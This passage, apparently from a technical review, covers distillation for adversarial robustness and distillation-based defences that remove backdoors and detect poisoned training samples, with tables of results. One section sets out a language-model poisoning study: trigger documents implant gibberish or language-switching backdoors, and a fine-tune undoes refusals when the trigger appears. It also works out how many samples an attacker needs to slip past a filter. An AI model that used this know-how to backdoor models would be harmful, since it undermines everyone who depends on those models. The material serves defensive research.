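ARD still uses hard labels to search for δ, and in the second term of its loss when α is below 1. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, replaced all of them with robust soft labels, which are the predictions of an adversarially trained teacher. Their method, RSLAD, minimises:

(1 − α) · KL(q(x), p(x)) + α · KL(q(x′), p(x))

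Here x′ is the altered image, within the permitted distance of x, that maximises KL(q(x′), p(x)). The attack in training therefore uses the image on which the student's output differs most from the teacher's output on x, rather than the one on which the student does worst against the hard label. Zi and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 because they found that robust soft labels made a higher one unnecessary.

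They then trained ResNet-18 students with the same loss but three kinds of soft label. Under AutoAttack, the students' accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.49% with robust soft labels, 47.88% with label smoothing and 42.87% with an ordinary teacher's predictions. Softening the labels evidently does not help much by itself, and an ordinary teacher's predictions did worse than a fixed smoothing rule even though they carry information about which classes resemble each other. On unaltered images, the student with robust soft labels had the lowest accuracy, 83.38%, and the one with label smoothing had the highest, 85.67%.

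RSLAD's student was 2.3 points more accurate under AutoAttack than ARD's, which scored 49.19%, but it had trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 200. When Zi and colleagues trained ARD's student for 300 passes, its accuracy rose to 49.70%, which cut RSLAD's lead to about 1.8 points.

### How much does the teacher contribute?

Later methods have added a little more. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with several methods and the same teacher, a WideResNet-34-10. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, the accuracies were:

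| Network and training method | No attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher: squeeze training | 84.75 | 54.33 |
| Student: ordinary training, no teacher | 95.28 | 0.00 |
| Student: PGD adversarial training, no teacher | 82.50 | 48.04 |
| Student: squeeze training, no teacher | 83.43 | 50.01 |
| Student: ARD | 83.29 | 50.01 |
| Student: RSLAD | 82.98 | 51.49 |
| Student: AdaAD | 84.28 | 52.02 |
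| Student: CGARD | 82.96 | 52.46 |

Squeeze training is a variant of adversarial training that also uses altered images with unusually low error. A student trained this way without a teacher did as well under AutoAttack as the ARD student. The best distilled student beat squeeze training by 2.45 points and PGD adversarial training by 4.42. The 2.45-point gap is the fair measure of what distillation adds, because squeeze training is the stronger of the two methods that don't use a teacher.

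AdaAD searches for the altered image on which teacher and student disagree most, and gives that image to both. CGARD, a new method from Li and colleagues, searches for two altered images together, one for each network. The teacher must be at least as confident in the correct class on its altered image as on the original. The student then learns from the teacher's predictions on both altered images. When the student learned from only one of the two sets of predictions, its accuracy under AutoAttack was about 51.8%.

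Li and colleagues reproduced all the competing results themselves and do not report how much results vary between training runs. CGARD's lead of 0.44 points over AdaAD could therefore be due to chance, although CGARD also came first with a MobileNetV2 student and on CIFAR-100.

Other recent work changes what the teacher passes on, or the teacher itself. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) introduced IGDM, which also trains the student to match the teacher's gradients with respect to the pixels. In *CARD*, a separate paper by the CGARD team, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a trained student to refine its teacher, then continue training the student with the refined teacher. They report better robustness in most of the settings they tried.

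### When a stronger teacher gives a weaker student

Zi and colleagues found that a student's robustness first rises with the size and robustness of its teacher, then falls. Their ResNet-18 did best with a WideResNet-34-10, about 4.5 times its size, and worse with larger teachers. They called this robust saturation and suggested that a small student cannot imitate a teacher that is too complex.

Size turned out to be an incomplete explanation. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, used RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with teachers from a public collection of robust models. These four show the pattern:

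| Teacher | Architecture | Teacher under AutoAttack (%) | Student under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 44.07 |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.94 |
| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38 | 41.08 |
| Chen | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94 | 52.21 |

The least robust of the four teachers produced the most robust student. The smallest teacher produced the least robust student, so a gap in size between teacher and student cannot explain the results. A ResNet-18 trained using TRADES without a teacher scored 46.46%, so two of the four teachers made the student less robust than it would have been without one.

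The two harmful teachers remain very confident in the correct class even on images altered to fool the student. Their soft labels are therefore almost hard labels, and distillation amounts to ordinary adversarial training. In the same experiments, PGD adversarial training without a teacher gave 40.85%, almost the same result as for the student of Gowal's model.

Overconfident labels lead to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. Accuracy under PGD fell from its peak by 5.44 and 7.01 points for the students of the harmful teachers, and by 0.2 points or less for the other two students. To test whether confidence was the cause, Lee and Chung mixed the correct hard label into the outputs of Rebuffi's model in growing proportions. The more they added, the less stable the student's predictions under attack became. This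 experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between teachers because it changes only the labels.

The proposed remedy, SAAD, weights each training image by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the altered copy. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes, so images on which the teacher is nearly certain count for little. With Bartoldson's model as teacher, SAAD raised the student's accuracy under AutoAttack to 50.34%, from 44.94% with IGDM, the method it builds on. A student trained with plain RSLAD and the much weaker Chen model as teacher still did better, at 52.21%, so choosing a more suitable teacher helped more than SAAD did.

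In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) offer a reason why a teacher's confidence can harm its student. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks with six robust training methods and found that all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For a WideResNet-34-10, the number was 1,559. Larger networks can thus learn many images that smaller ones cannot, and a large teacher may be confident about an image for reasons its student lacks the capacity to represent.

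If such a teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, training keeps raising the student's probability until it matches, which the student can achieve only by memorising accidental details of the image that an attacker can later exploit. If the teacher gives the class only 0.3, training stops raising the student's probability much sooner. Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a simplified two-class model where the student cannot use one of the features. Their proof shows that the mechanism is possible, but doesn't show that it explains every failure in real networks.

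They also compared an overconfident teacher with an uncertain one across five distillation methods. At the end of training, after the students had overfitted, their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 40.68% with the overconfident teacher and 50.59% with the uncertain one. Under PGD, the gap between the two groups was 12.5 points at the end of training. If the reported falls from peak accuracy refer to the same attack, the gap was only about 5.8 points at the peaks, so stopping early would close roughly half of the final gap.

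Lee and Chung propose a quick test for choosing a teacher. They train one network adversarially, collect the training images it gets wrong, and measure each candidate teacher's entropy on those images under attack. Higher entropy predicted a more robust student. The teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack correlated negatively with the student's, so it was a misleading guide.

Even with well-chosen teachers, the best ResNet-18 students in these papers reach only 52% to 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. IGDM reached 52.73% with an uncertain teacher, and SAAD reached 52.69%. Both are more than 20 points below the strongest teacher.

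### Defensive distillation outside image classification

Researchers have also applied the original method to tasks other than image classification. Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) tested it on two text classifiers in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*. One sorted news articles into four categories, and the other sorted film reviews into good and bad.

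The attack goes through a text word by word, starting with the words that have the largest gradients. It deletes adverbs. It replaces other words or inserts new ones next to them, using synonyms, common typing errors and words that occur in only one class. For example, inserting "Yukos" into a report on an Olympic basketball match changed the predicted category from sports to world news.

| Measure | News, undefended | News, distilled | Reviews, undefended | Reviews, distilled |
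|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack (%) | 75.9 | 72.8–74.4 | 88.5 | 78.0–82.5 |
| Attack success (%) | 98.2 | 97.2–98.1 | 98.4 | 96.1–97.4 |
| Average number of changes | 3.52 | 3.94–4.47 | 14.76 | 17.31–19.29 |

(The ranges cover temperatures from 10 to 40.)

The defence barely affected the attack and lowered the review classifier's accuracy by 6 to 10.5 points. Adversarial texts made for an undefended news classifier also transferred to the distilled classifiers almost as often as to a newly trained undefended network (about 33% compared with 37%).

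Soll and colleagues did not adapt their attack to the defence, and apparently did not need to. The attack uses gradients only to decide which words to change first, so masked gradients would make it less efficient but not stop it. The small rise in the number of changes fits this explanation. Their training procedure may also have caused little masking. As they describe it, they trained the teacher as usual, raised the temperature only to compute the soft labels, and gave hard labels a 10% weight in the student's loss. The experiment is good evidence that soft labels do not protect text classifiers, but it is not an exact repetition of the original defence.

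In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, researchers first used distillation to move a trained system's behaviour into a smaller network. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a later defensive version that adds a robustness term to the loss but needs no adversarial examples in training. According to the survey, defensive distillation is insufficient alone and should be combined with adversarial training and methods that detect attacks. The survey also notes that small errors can accumulate over a series of decisions even if the defence smooths the response to each input, a difficulty that image classifiers do not have.

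*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original JSMA results and credits the "remarkable improvement" to smaller gradients. These hindered the attack but did not remove the adversarial examples close to the original inputs.

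## How can distillation disable a backdoor and identify poisoned samples?

A student learns to imitate its teacher only on the inputs it trains on, so a student that trains only on unaltered images can lose most of a robust teacher's robustness. The same limitation is useful when the teacher has a backdoor, because a backdoored network misbehaves only when its input contains the trigger. If the defender distils the network on clean inputs, the student has no examples of the trigger from which to learn the attacker's response. In *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, Yoshida and Fujino (2020) used this idea to disable backdoors in image classifiers. They also compared the student's predictions with the teacher's to identify the poisoned samples.

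### What the student's loss leaves out

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, write the student's loss as an average over clean inputs *x*:

loss = average over clean *x* of KL(p(x) ‖ q(x))

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities given by the backdoored teacher and the student, both at temperature T. If *x\** is the same input with the trigger added, neither p(x\*) nor q(x\*) appears in the loss. Two students that give identical probabilities for every clean road sign therefore have the same loss, even if one classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign and the other classifies it as a stop sign.

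In a toy model, the logit for "speed limit" is w₁a + w₂b, where *a* measures how much the sign looks like a speed-limit sign, and *b* is 1 if the yellow square is present and 0 otherwise. The poisoned samples have given the teacher a large w₂, say 8. During distillation, the gradient for the student's w₂ is b(q − p)/T, where *q* and *p* are the student's and teacher's probabilities for "speed limit". On clean images *b* is 0, so the gradient is 0 and w₂ never changes. A student that starts with w₂ close to 0 therefore finishes without a backdoor, while one that starts as a copy of its teacher keeps w₂ = 8.

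Real networks have no separate weight for the trigger. The neurons that respond to it also respond to ordinary features, so training on clean images changes the response to the trigger, but does not steer it towards or away from the target class. The soft labels may also carry some information about the backdoor. Hinton and colleagues' student learned from soft labels to recognise a 3 without seeing one. Similarly, if the teacher partly mistakes something in a clean image for the trigger, such as a yellow patch of another shape, its soft label for that image could reveal part of the backdoor. A student trained with this loss can therefore be free of the backdoor, but is not guaranteed to be.

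Pang and colleagues tested the method on backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers with 5,000 clean images, for which the defender had no labels. They compared it with fine-tuning, which continues to train the backdoored network on clean, labelled images. For four of the attacks they tried, the results were:

| Attack | Attack success, no defence (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After distillation (%) | Clean accuracy, before and after distillation (%) |
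|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.93 | 9.70 | 3.00 | 92.76, 92.15 |
| Blended | 100.00 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 94.48, 93.16 |
| Input-aware | 91.35 | 9.46 | 1.96 | 87.46, 86.42 |
| Label-consistent | 99.55 | 97.14 | 1.81 | 94.51, 93.17 |

The blended attack mixes a pattern into the image, and the input-aware attack makes a different trigger for each image. The label-consistent attack adds its trigger only to images from the target class, so every poisoned sample has a correct label.

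The attack success rates after distillation are close to those of a network without a backdoor. If a classifier with 92.15% accuracy spread its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 0.9% of the images from other classes to the target class. The 3.00% rate for BadNets is somewhat higher, which could mean that a trace of the backdoor survived or only that the trigger makes images harder to recognise.

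The clean images do not have to show the classes the network was trained to recognise. Pang and colleagues also distilled with photographs from a different collection, and the method still worked against most of the attacks, though not all. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) reports that, across ten attacks, ordinary distillation on clean training images did not pass on the backdoors, but distillation without the original data sometimes did.

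### Why the starting weights matter

Fine-tuning also used clean images, but it hardly affected the label-consistent backdoor. The toy model suggests that this is because fine-tuning starts from the backdoored weights, and clean images provide no gradient that would reduce the weight attached to the trigger.

Pang and colleagues avoid this by replacing some of the student's weights before distillation. The student begins as a copy of the teacher. In each layer, the defender picks a fraction of the weights at random and gives them new random values:

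W = (1 − m) · W_teacher + m · W_random

The mask *m* is 1 for the weights to be replaced and 0 for the others. The fraction of weights replaced is larger in the deep layers, which are closest to the output, and smaller in the shallow ones. Pang and colleagues chose this rule after plotting how networks with different starting weights grouped clean and triggered images. When only the first or second layer had random weights, the network no longer separated the clean classes but still linked the trigger to the target class. Randomizing only a deep layer partly removed the backdoor and kept the clean classes separate. Replacing the same fraction in every layer broke the backdoor but also mixed up the clean classes, so the student would have had much more to relearn from 5,000 images.

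These plots cover one attack on one dataset, so they are weak evidence about where backdoors are located. The success rates in the table are better evidence that the rule works in practice.

Distillation can fail almost completely to remove a backdoor when the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher. *BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applied ordinary distillation to text classifiers with six kinds of backdoor, and the average attack success rate fell only from 95.95% to 92.9%. The student in this test probably started with all of the teacher's weights, as it does in the paper's own method. An exact copy already matches its teacher on every input, so the distillation loss starts at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

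### Would the original defensive procedure remove a backdoor?

Defensive distillation, as Papernot and colleagues designed it, would probably preserve a backdoor, because the student trains on all of the teacher's training images. If 500 of those images contain a trigger, a backdoored teacher gives the target class the highest probability on nearly all of them. The student trains on the same 500 images, with labels that might give the target class a probability of 0.98 instead of 1. A high temperature would make these labels softer, but they would still favour the target class.

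This is a deduction from the procedure, not a measured result. The essential difference between the two uses of distillation is that defensive distillation changes only the labels, whereas a defence against backdoors has to change the images. Starting the student from random weights would not help if the poisoned images were kept, because they would teach it the backdoor again.

### Comparing the student with its teacher

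Yoshida and Fujino assume that the defender has a network trained on a poisoned dataset and can collect clean images. The images need no labels because the network's own outputs serve as labels. This makes the method practical for Gu and colleagues' customer, who buys a trained network and may have no training data. For example, someone who buys a road sign classifier can photograph ordinary signs without sorting them into classes. Yoshida and Fujino used unlabelled data two years before Pang and colleagues described their own method as the first to do so.

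According to Yoshida and Fujino, the distilled network performed as well as one trained without a backdoor. In *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2020), they added a way to find the poisoned samples, and they combined both uses in *Disabling Backdoor and Identifying Poison Data by using Knowledge Distillation* (2020). The whole procedure is:

1. Take the network trained on the suspect dataset as the teacher.
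2. Distil a student from it on clean, unlabelled images.
3. Run both networks on every sample in the suspect dataset.
4. Treat a sample as poisoned if the two networks assign it to different classes.

The first two steps are enough to disable the backdoor. The last two also require the training data, so a customer who has only the finished network cannot do them.

The comparison works because the two networks should differ mainly in how they respond to the trigger. For a classifier of road signs whose target class is "speed limit", four cases are possible:

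| Training sample | Teacher's prediction | Student's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | Stop | Stop | Kept, correctly |
| Stop sign with trigger, labelled "speed limit" | Speed limit | Stop | Flagged, correctly |
| Clean stop sign that the student misreads | Stop | Yield | Flagged by mistake |
| Speed-limit sign with trigger, labelled "speed limit" | Speed limit | Speed limit | Missed |

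The number of false alarms depends on how closely the student matches its teacher on clean samples. The teacher trained on these samples and may have memorised unusual ones that the student has never seen, so the two may disagree more often on the training set than on new images. The clean samples the student flags by mistake are also likely to be the unusual ones, which are harder to replace than typical examples.

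The last row of the table describes a label-consistent attack. Both networks recognise a speed-limit sign, the teacher perhaps because of the trigger and the student because of the sign itself, so comparing their predictions doesn't identify the sample as poisoned. Such attacks often distort the image to make the network depend on the trigger. The student may then misread a badly distorted sign, and its disagreement with the teacher would expose the sample. Distillation can still remove the backdoor, as it did in Pang and colleagues' tests, even if the defender cannot find the poisoned samples.

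### An example with 10,000 samples

The following figures are invented. A training set has 10,000 samples, of which 500 are poisoned. The student and the teacher disagree on 95% of the poisoned samples and on 3% of the clean ones:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 285 | 760 |
| Kept | 25 | 9,215 | 9,240 |
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The two networks seldom disagree on a clean sample, but clean samples are so much more common that they make up 285 of the 760 flagged samples (37.5%). This share grows when the attacker poisons fewer samples. With only 50 poisoned samples and the same rates of disagreement, the comparison would flag about 48 of them and 299 clean ones, so about six in seven flagged samples would be clean.

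The defender can often reduce this number by grouping the flagged samples by the class the teacher predicts. If the backdoor has a single target class, the teacher assigns all 475 flagged poisoned samples to it, while the 285 false alarms are probably spread over many classes. A class with far more flagged samples than the others is therefore the likely target, and the defender can return flagged samples from the other classes to the training set. Inspecting the remaining samples may then reveal a visible trigger. Grouping by class would work less well against an attack with several target classes.

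After removing the flagged samples, the defender can train a new network on the remaining 9,240 or continue training the student on them. Either may improve accuracy, because these samples have labels and probably outnumber the clean images used for distillation. But both expose the network to the 25 poisoned samples that the comparison missed. Deploying the student as it is avoids that risk but gives up any accuracy the extra training would have added.

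### Can 25 poisoned samples matter?

Removing 475 poisoned samples reduces the poisoned share of the data from 5% to 0.27%. Whether that is enough depends on what a backdoor needs, a certain share of the training data or a certain number of poisoned samples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number matters far more than the share, at least in language models.

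The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

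Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and they considered an increase of 50 enough to show a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

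They found the same pattern with a different backdoor and at a later stage of training. In one test, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Varying the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% made little difference, as long as the model had seen the same number of poisoned samples. In another, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned samples still largely determined the attack's success when they increased the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000.

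If image classifiers behave in the same way, the number of remaining samples, 25, indicates the danger better than their 0.27% share. Twenty-five is well below the 100 documents that failed to implant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. But that result applies to one backdoor in language models trained from scratch, and it does not transfer to a road-sign classifier.

The threshold may also be lower for image classifiers. When Souly and colleagues put many poisoned samples into the same training batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. An image classifier usually passes over its training set many times, so 25 poisoned samples could affect 2,500 steps in 100 passes. If their explanation is right, this repetition could make up for a small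 number of samples, though their experiments did not test this.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add more poison. If the comparison removes 95% of the poisoned samples, an attacker who wants 250 to remain must insert 5,000. That would be half of a dataset of 10,000, which the defender would surely notice, but only 0.05% of a dataset of 10 million. A 95% detection rate therefore forces the attacker to insert 20 times as many poisoned samples but does not rule out the attack. The defender of a large dataset needs to know how many poisoned samples remain, not only what percentage the filter removed.

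Further training on trusted data may weaken what remains of a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took models with the language-switching backdoor and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell varied with how they had distributed the poisoned samples during the earlier training. They had only three such comparisons, too few to show which distribution makes a backdoor last longest.

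### BeDKD: when agreement marks poison

BeDKD, a method by Wu and colleagues, builds a second network that keeps the backdoor but can no longer perform the normal task. It marks a sample as poisoned when this network agrees with the original. Yoshida and Fujino's second network instead performs the normal task without the backdoor, so they mark samples on which the two networks disagree.

The defender copies the backdoored network, takes a small set of clean texts with known labels, changes every label to a wrong one, and trains the copy on them. This changes how the copy behaves on clean text, but its response to the trigger should stay much the same because the trigger does not appear in these examples. The same effect makes ordinary fine-tuning a poor defence, but it is useful here because it preserves the backdoor while the rest of the network changes.

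Training on wrong labels alone also disturbed the backdoor, so Wu and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

loss = α · L_hard + (1 − α) · L_soft

L_hard is the cross-entropy with the wrong labels. L_soft keeps the copy close to the original network by matching its probabilities at a temperature of 1.5 and the values in its last hidden layer. Wu and colleagues set α to 0.3.

Both loss terms apply to the same clean texts but push the copy's predictions in opposite directions, so the copy need not become completely wrong. In a simplified case that leaves out the hidden layer, sets the temperature to 1, and assumes the original network is certain of the correct class, the loss is lowest when the copy gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3. The copy still predicts the correct class, but with much less confidence. The method can detect this change because it compares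 probabilities, not only predicted classes.

The score for each training sample is the mean difference between the two networks' probabilities:

MEPD(x) = (1/K) · Σᵢ |pᵢ(x) − dᵢ(x)|

Here K is the number of classes, and *p* and *d* are the probabilities from the backdoored network and the altered copy, respectively. A sample counts as poisoned if its score is below a threshold γ. For example, if the classifier sorts film reviews into good and bad, the backdoored network might return (0.95, 0.05) on a clean review and the copy (0.60, 0.40), which gives a score of 0.35. On a review with the trigger, they might return (0.99, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.03), which gives a score of 0.02. With γ = 0.1, only the second review counts as poisoned.

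Wu and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.05 and 0.25 worked, and that 0.1 gave the best balance between missed poison and false alarms. In practice, a defender can measure only the false alarms, by running the test on samples known to be clean. The right threshold also depends on the number of classes, K. The differences can add up to at most 2, so the score cannot exceed 2/K. With more than 20 classes, the score is always below 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 would mark every sample as poisoned.

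The test caught visible triggers far better than hidden ones. On SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the error rates were:

| Attack | Trigger | Poisoned samples missed (%) | Clean samples flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadWords | Rare words | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| AddSent | A fixed sentence | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| SynBkd | A sentence structure | 42.12 | 1.38 |
| StyBkd | A writing style | 50.23 | 1.49 |
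| AttrBkd | A textual attribute | 6.08 | 2.06 |
| BGMAttack | AI-generated wording | 29.28 | 1.03 |

Without the second loss term, the test missed about 62% of the poisoned samples on average and flagged about 14% of the clean ones. With it, the averages fell to about 21% and 1%.

At the error rates for StyBkd, the method would miss 251 of the 500 poisoned samples in the invented dataset of 10,000. That is ten times as many as in the earlier example, and a network trained on the remaining data might well learn the backdoor again. The method is therefore a poor filter against paraphrased triggers, but Wu and colleagues did not design it as a filter, since they need only a few dozen poisoned samples for the next step.

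The reversed test might also find the label-consistent samples that Yoshida and Fujino's comparison misses. Both networks in the reversed test respond to the trigger, so they should agree on a triggered sample even if its label is correct. On ordinary samples of the same class, however, the altered copy should become less certain. This is again a deduction, since all six attacks that Wu and colleagues tried change the poisoned samples' labels.

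### Removing the backdoor with the samples found

BeDKD uses the samples it identifies to push the network away from the backdoor. The backdoored network serves as the teacher, with its weights fixed, and the student starts as a copy of it. Training alternates between two steps:

- "Trust distillation" trains the student on clean texts to match their labels and the teacher's outputs.
- "Punish distillation" uses the same loss with its sign reversed, on the samples identified as poisoned, so the student moves away from the teacher's outputs and the attacker's label.

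Clean data alone hardly changes an exact copy of the teacher, but training now strongly pushes the copy to change its behaviour on inputs with the trigger. Other distillation defences, some older than BeDKD, match the networks' internal features instead.

Wu and colleagues used 320 clean texts per class and 32 poisoned ones. Besides SST2, they tested the method on OLID, a set of posts labelled as offensive or not, and AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories. The backdoored networks were versions of BERT, a widely used language model. Averaged over the six attacks, the results were:

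| Dataset | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 95.95 | 1.79 | 89.98 | 90.52 |
| OLID | 97.81 | 1.27 | 80.19 | 82.07 |
| AGNews | 99.19 | 0.81 | 93.57 | 93.63 |

(The clean-accuracy averages exclude a network without a backdoor, which Wu and colleagues include in theirs.) The best competing defence on SST2 left an average attack success rate of 27.25%.

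The defence lowers clean accuracy for some attacks, although the average does not show this. On SST2, BGMAttack had reduced the backdoored network's accuracy to 83.14%, and the defence raised it to 90.25%. Averaged over the other five attacks, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points. On OLID, accuracy rose for three attacks and fell by up to 3.1 points for the other three.

Identifying the poisoned samples accounts for much of the improvement. On SST2, the average attack success rate was 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 92.9% after ordinary distillation. When Wu and colleagues added the samples that the altered copy flagged as poisoned to these two methods, the rates fell to 24.4% and 43.3%, respectively. Alternating between trust and punishment reduced the rate to 1.8%.

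Punishment trains the student to avoid the target class, but not to choose the correct one. With two classes this makes no difference, because the only other class is the correct one. AGNews has four classes, so a student with a low attack success rate could still be choosing another wrong class. The student could also learn to avoid the target class when it is correct. If the target class is "good", for example, the student might classify a favourable review that contains the trigger as bad. The usual measures would not reveal this, because clean accuracy excludes triggered texts and attack success rate normally counts only texts from other classes.

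The results also depend on the balance between clean and poisoned data. With 32 poisoned samples, increasing the clean texts from 320 to 640 per class raised StyBkd's attack success rate from 4.86% to 10.09%, because punishment had less influence. With 80 per class, the rate was 1.94%, but clean accuracy fell from 90.59% to 87.84%. The clean texts can come from a different source than the training data. On OLID, the method reduced average attack success to 1.02% with texts from a separate hate-speech dataset and to 1.54% with texts written by GPT-4o.

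Wu and colleagues also found that the defence worked about equally well with 10% and 5% of the data poisoned. Both shares are far above the fractions of a per cent in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If only 10 of 10,000 samples were poisoned, then at the average error rates on SST2 the test would flag about 8 of them and roughly 126 clean samples. Most of the punishment would then apply to clean text, unless the samples with the lowest scores were mostly poisoned.

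## How do later distillation methods remove backdoors?

Yoshida and Fujino train the student to match only its teacher's output probabilities. Most later methods train it to match something else, such as which parts of an image the teacher's inner layers respond to. The data the defender needs also varies, from a few thousand unlabelled images to the entire poisoned training set.

### Neural Attention Distillation

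Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, proposed a method (NAD) that later work often uses for comparison. The defender has a backdoored network and a small set of clean images with labels:

1. Copy the network and fine-tune the copy on the clean images. The copy is the teacher, and its weights no longer change.
2. Use the original backdoored network as the student.
3. Train the student on the same clean images to predict their labels and to match the teacher's attention maps.

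An attention map records how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which detects a different feature and produces its own grid of values. If Fᵢ is the grid for channel *i*, NAD squares every value and adds the channels together:

A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

Suppose a layer has two channels and covers two positions, an animal and the background. If the student's channels return (1, 2) for the animal and (3, 0) for the background, its attention map is (5, 9). If the teacher's channels return (2, 2) and (1, 0), its map is (8, 1). NAD divides each map by its length to remove differences in overall strength. The maps become (0.49, 0.87) and (0.99, 0.12), and the distance between them is 0.91. Training reduces this distance by making the student respond more to the animal and less to the background.

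The complete loss is:

loss = CE(q(x), y) + β · Σₗ ‖aₗ(teacher) − aₗ(student)‖₂

The first term is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the correct label. aₗ in the second term is the normalised attention map at depth *l*, and β sets the weight given to the maps. Li and colleagues compared maps at three depths of a small image classifier, WideResNet-16-1.

They gave the defender 5% of the training data, clean and labelled, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The student trained on these images for 10 passes. Against six attacks, the results were:

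| Attack | Attack success, no defence (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After NAD (%) | Clean accuracy, before and after NAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 17.18 | 4.77 | 85.65, 81.17 |
| Trojan | 100 | 71.76 | 19.63 | 81.24, 79.16 |
| Blended | 99.97 | 36.60 | 4.04 | 84.95, 81.68 |
| Label-consistent | 99.21 | 75.08 | 9.18 | 82.43, 80.34 |
| Sinusoidal | 99.91 | 9.18 | 2.52 | 84.36, 81.95 |
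| Reflection | 95.16 | 14.38 | 3.18 | 82.38, 80.73 |
| Average | 99.04 | 37.36 | 7.22 | 83.50, 80.83 |

(The sinusoidal attack adds faint stripes to an image, and the reflection attack adds what looks like a reflection in glass. The reflection test used German road signs, and the others used CIFAR-10.)

NAD removed far more of the backdoors than fine-tuning did, with about the same loss of clean accuracy. The exception is the Trojan attack, which computes its trigger from the network's last layer and still succeeded about one time in five after NAD. NAD also needs enough clean data. With 1% of the training set instead of 5%, the average attack success rate was 35.93%.

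Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, which a defender cannot do without knowing the attack. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. This rule requires no knowledge of the trigger, but following it may not reproduce the results in the table.

Li and colleagues also tried to design an attack against their own method. They put the trigger in the centre of CIFAR-10 images, where the object usually is, so that it would change the attention maps less. The strongest version succeeded 90.77% of the time after fine-tuning and 5.83% of the time after NAD. This attack only moves and fades the trigger, and they left more advanced adaptive attacks to future work.

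### Why can a backdoored teacher help?

The teacher in neural attention distillation (NAD) may still have a working backdoor. After fine-tuning, the label-consistent attack still succeeded 75.08% of the time, but it succeeded only 9.18% of the time against a student trained with a fine-tuned teacher, so the student cannot simply be copying its teacher.

Li and colleagues argue that matching attention maps also changes backdoor neurons that clean images do not activate, because the maps combine the responses of all the channels. This cannot be true of a channel whose value Fᵢ is exactly zero on every clean image. The derivative of Fᵢ² is 2Fᵢ, which is also zero, so the maps provide no gradient for that channel. The argument could still apply to channels that respond weakly to clean images.

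Making the student match the teacher's raw channel values works much worse than making it match the teacher's attention maps. In the same test, BadNets still succeeded 98.44% of the time with raw values, compared with 3.81% with attention maps. Even fine-tuning without a teacher did better than matching raw values. This is probably because the teacher began as a copy of the student, so matching every channel keeps the student close to its backdoored weights. Attention maps leave the student more freedom, because many combinations of channel values add up to the same total.

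One training run suggests that NAD may also work partly by damaging the network and letting it relearn its task from clean images. After one pass through those images, a BadNets student's attack success rate had fallen from 100% to 1.36%, but its clean accuracy had also fallen, from 85.86% to 47.25%. By the fifth pass, accuracy was back to 81.55% and attack success was 4.21%.

Training for longer does not help, because the student starts to overfit to its partly cleaned teacher after about 20 passes. Repeating the whole procedure sometimes raised attack success by about 2 points. Li and colleagues recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out clean images no longer improves.

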